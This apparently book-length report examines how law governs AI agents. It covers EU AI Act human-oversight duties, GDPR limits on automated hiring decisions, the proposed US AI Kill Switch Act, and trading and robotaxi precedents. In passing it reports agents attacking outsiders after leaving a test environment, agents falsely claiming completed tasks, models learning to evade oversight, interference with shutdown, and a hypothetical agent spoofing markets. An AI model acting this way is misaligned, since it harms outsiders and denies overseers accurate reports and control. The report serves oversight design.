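Agents told to obey the law can still get it wrong. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical trading firm that tells its agent to follow securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent has learned from a version of the US Code that predates the explicit ban on spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead the market. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it widely. An agent would need current law and a way to ask for advice when the answer was unclear.

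An agent that lacks intentions in the legal sense could conclude that it never commits a crime that requires intent. A workable rule might be for the agent to refuse to do anything that would be a crime for a person with the same information.

OpenAI's test shows a practical difficulty in measuring how well a model can hack. Testers have to reduce the model's tendency to refuse, and the same change might make it more willing to attack outsiders. Developers would need models that attack only the targets their testers own. Training alone can't guarantee that, so the test environment would still have to stop a disobedient agent from reaching other systems.

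Designing agents to follow the law also does not settle who should be punished when that design fails, but it could provide evidence. Under Slabe's offence, a developer could show the court how often its agents had refused illegal acts in testing. The court would then have to decide how many failures a reasonable company would have accepted before deploying them.

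## Can an unattended agent meet a legal duty of human oversight?

Courts apply liability and criminal law after an agent has done harm. Legislators can also require that a person be able to supervise an AI system while it runs, as the EU did in its AI Act. Whether an agent may work unattended overnight under such a rule depends on what the supervisor must be able to do, and when.

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk uses, which include hiring but not restocking a shop, so they wouldn't apply to the order for 400 units. Suppose the shop is in Dublin and the owner needs a Saturday assistant. One evening she gives her agent 60 applications and tells it to find the best candidates. Overnight it ranks them, invites the top five to interviews, emails rejections to the bottom 45 and keeps the other ten in reserve.

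### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its developer intends it for one of eight sensitive areas. These include hiring, education, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

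The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, shortly before most would have taken effect. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Article lists what an overseer must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, and Gardhouse and colleagues give the wording, which comes to this for the hiring agent:

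| What the owner must be able to do | Does someone have to be there when the agent acts? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | No, she can learn this beforehand |
| Monitor it and notice anomalies | Partly, because software can watch all night but someone has to respond to its alerts |
| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Only when she is judging its output |
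| Interpret its output correctly | Not for a ranking, but she sees an email too late if the agent has already sent it |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes for overriding an action before it takes effect, no for reversing it later |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Yes, or someone must be quickly reachable |

The Article requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", which doesn't oblige them to watch every step. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that approval before an action is necessary only where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

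A special rule for biometric identification supports this reading. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators required people at the moment of decision only for this kind of system, although they evidently could have done so for others.

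An unattended run is therefore not automatically a breach. But Nannini and colleagues also stress that oversight has to be effective during use, so it isn't enough for the developer to provide the means. For example, a stop button on the owner's phone wouldn't protect the applicants while the owner is asleep.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the list suits agents at all, because it assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. The hiring agent might compare all 60 applications in a few minutes, so the owner couldn't follow its work even if she stayed up to watch.

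### What falls to the business that uses the agent

The Act requires less of deployers. They must assign oversight to a competent person with the necessary training and authority, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't have to implement them.

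That reading seems too narrow. Article 26 mentions the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the deployer is supposed to implement them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also think that deployers' duties under Article 26 could include setting an agent's limits.

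The owner might even take on the developer's duties. If she uses a general-purpose agent for hiring, and its developer did not intend it for any high-risk use, Article 25 can make her the provider of a high-risk system. She would then have to ensure that the system's design allows effective oversight, although she probably couldn't change the design.

Assigning oversight to someone doesn't give that person real control. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that overseers could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented.

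### Decisions made solely by software

The GDPR already restricts the agent's rejections. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

Article 22 has three exceptions, which let an organisation automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities have suggested that the first exception might cover an employer that has to shortlist from tens of thousands of applications. That exception would be hard to justify for 60 applications, which the owner could read in an evening. Consent is also doubtful, because applicants may feel they can't refuse.

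Even when the contract or consent exception applies, applicants can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards work after an overnight run, but they help only applicants who know about them and ask in time.

The owner could avoid a solely automated decision if the agent only drafted the rejections and she made the decisions herself in the morning, but she would have to consider the applications. Under the authorities' guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. If she clicked "send all" without reading anything, the agent would still have made the decisions.

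The agent's ranking of applicants might itself count as a decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score counted as one because lenders relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. An applicant could argue that the agent's owner relied just as heavily on the ranking.

Article 14 therefore concerns whether a person could have intervened effectively, while Article 22 concerns whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. An agent with excellent monitoring and a working stop control could satisfy Article 14 and still violate Article 22.

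### Reviewing actions before, during and after they happen

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In retrospective oversight, the owner reviews what the agent has done, for example by reading the log in the morning. In real-time oversight, she can intervene while the agent is acting, for example by answering a request for confirmation. Continuous oversight is ongoing monitoring of the whole system, such as a weekly check on which applicants it rejects.

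Retrospective review works well for the ranking, because the owner can change it before anyone relies on it. It works badly for the emails, because a rejected applicant may have accepted another job by the time the owner writes again. Nannini and colleagues list payments, changes to production databases and the release of code to live systems as other actions that may be irreversible. They argue that if such an action creates an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the system needs to allow intervention in real time.

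A delay can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. If the mail server held every rejection until noon, the owner could cancel the wrong ones that morning. Railway's delay on deletions works the same way. A delay wouldn't suit every task, since a delayed response to a cyberattack could be worse than an immediate but imperfect one.

Checking each action separately also misses harm that builds up gradually. Baum and colleagues describe a research leader whose agent manages her correspondence and declines meetings when her calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week most of the people it has turned away are students seeking supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved that pattern. The hiring agent might reject most people who had taken time off to raise children, with a plausible reason each time. Continuous monitoring could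 reveal such a pattern, but approving the emails one by one probably wouldn't.

An overseer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Nannini et al. and Baum et al. both cite a red-teaming study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the system's state showed they hadn't. The owner should therefore check the mail server's record to see which emails went out.

### Holding one action while the others continue

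If the agent stopped completely whenever it needed a person, businesses would be tempted to ask for approval less often. Nannini and colleagues propose holding only the risky action and any steps that use its result. Software would trace how the steps depend on one another and let the rest continue. For the hiring task, it might produce this plan:

| Step | What it uses | What happens overnight |
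|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the applications | The applications | Runs |
| 2. Write interview questions | The job description | Runs |
| 3. Find free interview times | The owner's calendar | Runs |
| 4. Send 45 rejections | Step 1 | Waits for the owner |
| 5. Move rejected applications to an archive | Record of emails sent in step 4 | Waits for step 4 |
| 6. Invite the top five | Steps 1 and 3 | Runs |

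When the owner approves step 4, the software rechecks the steps that depend on it before running them, because circumstances may have changed. For example, an applicant might have written at 7 a.m. to correct a date on her application.

The plan has a weakness at step 6. Suppose the owner sees in the morning that the agent has marked down everyone with a gap in their employment. She can cancel the rejections, but the agent has already invited the wrong five people. The invitations didn't use the result of step 4, so the software didn't hold them, even though both steps relied on the same faulty ranking. A safer rule would also hold any consequential action that relies on the same doubtful information as a held step. Fewer steps would then run overnight, but the owner would have a real chance to correct the mistake.

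The software also has to decide which actions to hold. Nannini and colleagues want this to depend on the individual case as well as the type of action. Their example is a credit score close to the approval threshold, where an error is more likely to change the outcome. For the shop, this could mean sending the owner the applications nearest the cut-off. Nannini and colleagues say that no existing enforcement system fully takes the individual case into account in this way.

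They would put these controls outside the AI model, because a model may have learned during training to evade oversight, either from examples in its data or because evasion earned rewards. An agent that could label its own actions as harmless could avoid the hold.

### Can a person oversee an agent in advance?

Baum and colleagues argue that people can exercise much of their oversight before the agent starts. The user writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers four things. For the hiring agent, it might read as follows:

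- **Purpose:** Find five people who could serve customers well on Saturdays.
- **Limits:** Read the applications and the calendar, but don't search for applicants on social media or send rejections.
- **Considerations:** Give people without shop experience a fair chance, and don't treat career breaks as a fault.
- **Reasons to ask a person:** An application mentions a disability, two criteria conflict, or the agent is unsure.

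The agent works within this agenda overnight. In the morning the owner compares what it did with what she wrote and revises the agenda for the next run. If she finds the agent ranked students last because they can't work during exams, she might realise she wouldn't mind covering those weeks herself.

For this to work, the owner must be able to express reasons as well as fixed rules, interpret the agent's actions in light of them, and reliably change its behaviour by revising them. Baum and colleagues match these conditions to the abilities listed in Article 14. For example, readable records help the owner monitor the system, and triggers that make the agent ask a person help the owner intervene.

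The Article requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which is hard to satisfy with oversight in advance. Baum and colleagues answer that an agent's period of use includes setting up each task and inspecting the result. That is plausible for an agent that works every night for a year, since the owner oversees it between runs.

It is less convincing for a single decision. The Article requires that she be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a general instruction about career breaks doesn't let her override one rejection at 2 a.m. Baum and colleagues partly accept this. They present advance oversight as a complement to intervention during the run, and the agenda determines when the agent has to call a person, though the agent should wait if nobody answers.

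Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can also create an illusion of control. A company could write a thoughtful document and file the inspection reports without changing anything. The misplaced confidence of the rule writers in Yan's experiment is a reason to take this risk seriously.

### Situations nobody foresaw

The agenda can include a trigger for unfamiliar situations. This helps when the agent recognises something unusual, such as an application in a language the owner doesn't read, but it fails when an unforeseen problem looks ordinary. For example, if the form on the shop's website cut off every answer after 200 characters, the agent might conclude that half the applicants write carelessly, and it would have no reason to ask anyone.

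If the owner limits the agent by listing forbidden actions, it may take any harmful action she didn't think of. If she lists the permitted actions instead and has the software block everything else, an unforeseen action has to wait for her. But a permitted action, such as ranking the cut-off answers, can still have consequences she didn't foresee.

Baum and colleagues accept that some harm will occur even under a good agenda. They argue that the user then owes the people affected an explanation, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It gives a rejected applicant someone to ask, but it is a moral duty, not a legal one, and they leave open who should pay compensation. An explanation after the harm also can't replace Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks.

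Although they argue for oversight in advance, they conclude that current agents don't seem to meet the three conditions in any demanding sense, and that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. They leave open whether deploying such an agent anyway would violate Article 14, because the oversight it requires depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context. Under the article's wording, the owner could reasonably argue that she complied if her agent only ranked applications overnight and left the invitations and rejections to her. Her case would be much weaker if the agent sent the rejections itself.

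### Why stopping may come too late

Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure as a last resort, but somebody or something has to decide when to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify the trigger for an automatic stop in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Undoing the agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

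Speed makes both problems worse. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and OpenAI's agents averaged about one action every ten seconds in their attack on Hugging Face. At that rate, if a company needed an hour to notice and stop the attack, the agents would take about 350 more actions in that time.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If the owner halts her agent after it has sent 20 of the 45 rejections, she has to find out who received one. An agent interrupted between paying a supplier and recording the payment might pay again when it restarts. To halt safely, an agent has to finish or cancel its current operation and leave a clear record.

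An automatic limit can act faster than a person. The mail server could suspend the agent's account after ten emails in a minute, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. This works when nobody is awake, but ten people might still receive the wrong email.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed stop controls for the most powerful AI systems. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

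The bill covers a system if its training used computing power worth over $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, including interference with a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

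After such an incident, the department could order the company to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup, because many businesses may depend on the same model. Suspending one dangerous agent's account would do far less damage than switching off a model that thousands of harmless agents also use.

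The department could use its emergency power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". In a fast attack, the company would have to use its own controls long before any order arrived. The bill's main contribution would be to ensure those controls exist.

The kill switch bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test, while the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The red-teaming exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the result is uncertain. Congress could fix this by covering any test that affects outsiders' systems.

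*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports Bill Gates's view that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a kill switch. He is right that a switch is of little use if nobody notices the problem, but monitoring also requires a way to stop the system to be useful, so systems should have both.

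The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September the Senate had blocked a similar proposal from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The framework also says organisations should require human approval at defined checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and check whether that oversight still works over time.

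Singapore's framework starts from what the agent can do, whereas the EU's oversight duty depends largely on the area in which a business uses the agent. The framework's advice would therefore cover the shop owner's stock agent as well as her hiring agent. Article 14 wouldn't apply to the stock agent, even if it could spend her entire bank balance. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, so an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected couldn't sue over a breach of the framework itself.

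As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance in February, the first from an EU supervisory authority to focus on how agents process personal data. It confirms that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides the purpose of the processing remains responsible for that processing, however autonomously the agent works.

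Technical standards will eventually give developers more detail on how to comply with Article 14, but they may not settle how agents can comply. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft international standard on human oversight assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. A group of agents working overnight passes its outputs from one agent to another instead.

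## How did the rules change when machines began to trade and drive?

Machines began trading shares and driving cars before AI agents could run a shop's ordering, and regulators have since rewritten some of the rules for trading and driving. Their experience is useful in writing rules for AI agents, although a trading program or a driverless car does only one kind of job.

### When orders stopped crossing a broker's desk

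A client who wanted to buy shares used to phone a broker, who acted as the client's legal agent and passed the order to the exchange. If a client who usually bought 400 shares ordered 400,000, a broker who knew them would probably query it. Each order also took time to handle, so nobody could repeat a mistake thousands of times in a morning.

Electronic trading let clients' programs send orders under the broker's market participant identifier, the code by which an exchange recognises a member. This resembles impersonation by an AI agent, because the exchange saw only the broker's identifier. Under "naked" access, the orders didn't pass through the broker's computers, so the broker had no chance to check them. *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* (Schapiro, 2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily US share trading. Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission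 (SEC), the main US markets regulator, compared it to lending your car keys to a friend without a licence.

The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, but it might learn of a problem too late. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), programs could already send 1,000 orders a second. A faulty program running at that rate for two minutes, at 300 shares an order and $20 a share, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

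### Automatic limits and a signature

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule ended naked access. A broker must now do the following:

- Reject any order that would take a client, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.
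- Keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so that a client can't loosen them.
- Review the controls every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

The limits have to work automatically, before an order reaches the exchange. One firm wanted to count only completed trades, which would have let a runaway program keep sending orders until enough had gone through to reach the limit. The SEC instead required brokers to count orders as the program sends them, though they may give less weight to those unlikely to result in a trade.

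The limit also applies to a client's total across exchanges. If a client has a $1 million limit and trades on five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each, but it can't raise the amount for one exchange just because the client hasn't used the amount for another. As with a daily spending limit on an AI agent, a client can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

Software now checks each order, as brokers used to do. People still set the limits, and a named executive has to vouch for the whole system.

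The EU has similar limits in the rules that accompany its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, which has applied since January 2018. These rules cover algorithmic trading, which the directive defines as trading in which a computer decides details such as price and quantity "with limited or no human intervention".

European firms must also test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. Each firm needs a stop function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the rules also require the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

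### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year. The fault was in Knight's order router, a conventional program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

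1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold. Power Peg could then no longer tell when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code used the same internal switch that had once activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation.
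3. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them.

In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had to deliver about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

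Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't send alerts or show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so it would have passed that limit in roughly one second. Even a looser limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million, assuming the same ratio of loss to position.

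### What the rule did and didn't achieve

Knight's case shows that a good rule doesn't help much if a firm wrongly believes it is complying. The rule already required the kind of automatic limits that would have contained the error. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they couldn't catch orders the router created.

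The chief executive's signature added little. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. An executive who depends on staff reports can sign an incorrect certification in good faith.

The rule did make it easier to hold Knight responsible. The SEC had to show only that the required controls were missing, not that anyone had intended the trades or known about the fault. It found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", but in securities law that means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting the findings. SEC (2013) describes the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. The action came more than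 14 months after the event, and the penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost.

Offences such as securities fraud are harder to adapt because they require scienter, a form of guilty knowledge. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person were behind a financial crime. A duty to maintain controls is a partial substitute. A regulator could penalise a broker for letting an agent's manipulative orders through, but that would not convict anyone of manipulation.

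One disaster also can't show how well the rule works overall. Automatic limits may have stopped many smaller errors since 2011, and a broker has no reason to publicise an order its software rejected.

### A ticket for an empty seat

A California traffic ticket is a notice to appear in court, which the driver signs. A conviction can bring a fine and points on the driver's licence, and a driver who collects enough points can lose the licence. The ticket therefore assumes a driver who is present, can show who they are and wants to keep driving. Parking tickets don't need a driver, because an officer can leave one on the windscreen and the registered owner has to pay.

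Before July 2026, California police could stop a driverless car and speak to the company that ran it, but they couldn't issue an ordinary ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after an illegal U-turn. They found nobody to ticket, so they contacted the company. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* says that driverless cars had "gotten away with it" until the rules changed.

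A state law, AB 1777, created a replacement, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the process in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it where the car's registration papers are kept or gives it to a company representative. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline.

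California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* starts the 72 hours when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV's memo starts them when the company receives it. If an officer leaves a notice in an empty car on Friday night and staff find it on Monday morning, most of the 72 hours have passed under the law, but none have under the memo.

The memo mentions no fine for the traffic violation itself, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company. A record of violations could matter more, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. If the DMV receives ten notices about the same illegal turn, it has reason to suspect a fault in every car in the fleet, and one software update might fix them all, whereas ten tickets to human drivers would correct at most ten people.

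AB 1777 also covers emergencies, when a notice would come too late. According to CalMatters' bill summary, emergency officials can tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

### Waymo loses the freeways

Companies need a permit from the California DMV to deploy driverless cars on the state's public roads, so the department can act against a fleet without a court case about any one car. It acted against Waymo this way in November 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Potter dates this incident to 6 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of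 Incidents*.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided. The DMV didn't have to prove negligence or find a person who had made a bad decision. Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

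The permit let the DMV restrict the part of the service that worried it and leave the rest running. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The company also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, as Potter points out.

Waymo has a reasonable reply to the order. By its own count, its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. Some passengers may be less safe if they now take human-driven cars on the freeway. But a low average crash rate can hide a recurring fault, and these totals don't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways or near road workers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so its past record may not reflect how today's cars drive.

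Permits have a weakness too, because a regulator can be wrong about whether a company has fixed a problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July. Three months later, its cars were driving into construction zones again.

### Would the same approach work for AI agents?

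Trading and driving ended up with a similar arrangement. A licensed firm took over duties that used to fall on the person acting, some limits apply before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can withdraw permission. General-purpose agents lack most of this:

| | Share trading in the US | Driverless cars in California | General-purpose AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | The broker | The manufacturer | Usually nobody |
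| What limits apply in advance? | Caps on each client and on the broker | Approved roads and conditions | Whatever the user, developer or service sets |
| Who can withdraw permission? | The SEC | The DMV | No single regulator |

The lack of a licence for agents matters less when their actions have to go through a regulated firm. The SEC regulates brokers rather than licensing clients' trading programs, because every order has to go through a broker. This approach carries over well to agent actions such as payments, which go through a bank or another payment firm. Regulators could require those firms to enforce a daily limit on each customer's agents and make an executive certify that the limit works, so the shop owner wouldn't need to certify anything.

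Existing rules already partly cover share trading by agents. The Market Access Rule applies to every order a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person, a program or an AI agent chose it. But the rule protects the broker and the market more than the customer. An agent that put someone's savings into one risky company would pass the checks if the order stayed within the account's limits. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee raised investor protection and the accountability of AI developers. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, wants them to tighten their controls on AI.

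Mistakes are harder to recognise outside financial markets. A broker can compare an order with the current share price, but nobody publishes how many snack bars a small shop normally orders. A bank or supplier could use the shop's past orders instead, much as the SEC expects brokers to consider a client's trading patterns. This check would flag an order ten times the usual size, but only if the shop was a regular customer.

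The approach fails where an agent's actions don't pass through any regulated firm. No licensed company checks an allergen claim before an agent publishes it on a shop's website, or checks whether an agent may use a password before it logs in to a rival's account. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an agent on a downloadable model, and then there is no operating company whose permit a regulator could withdraw. Police can spot a robotaxi without a permit and tow it away, but website operators often can't tell that a visitor is an agent.

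Legislators could license developers instead, but suspending a licence would also shut down a model's harmless uses. To avoid that, they would need a narrower restriction, like barring driverless cars only from freeways. A regulator could suspend one type of action, such as making payments. The developer might then disable the agent's payment tool, but a user could still give the agent a card number to type into a website. The suspension would work reliably only if banks could recognise the agent's payments and refused them.
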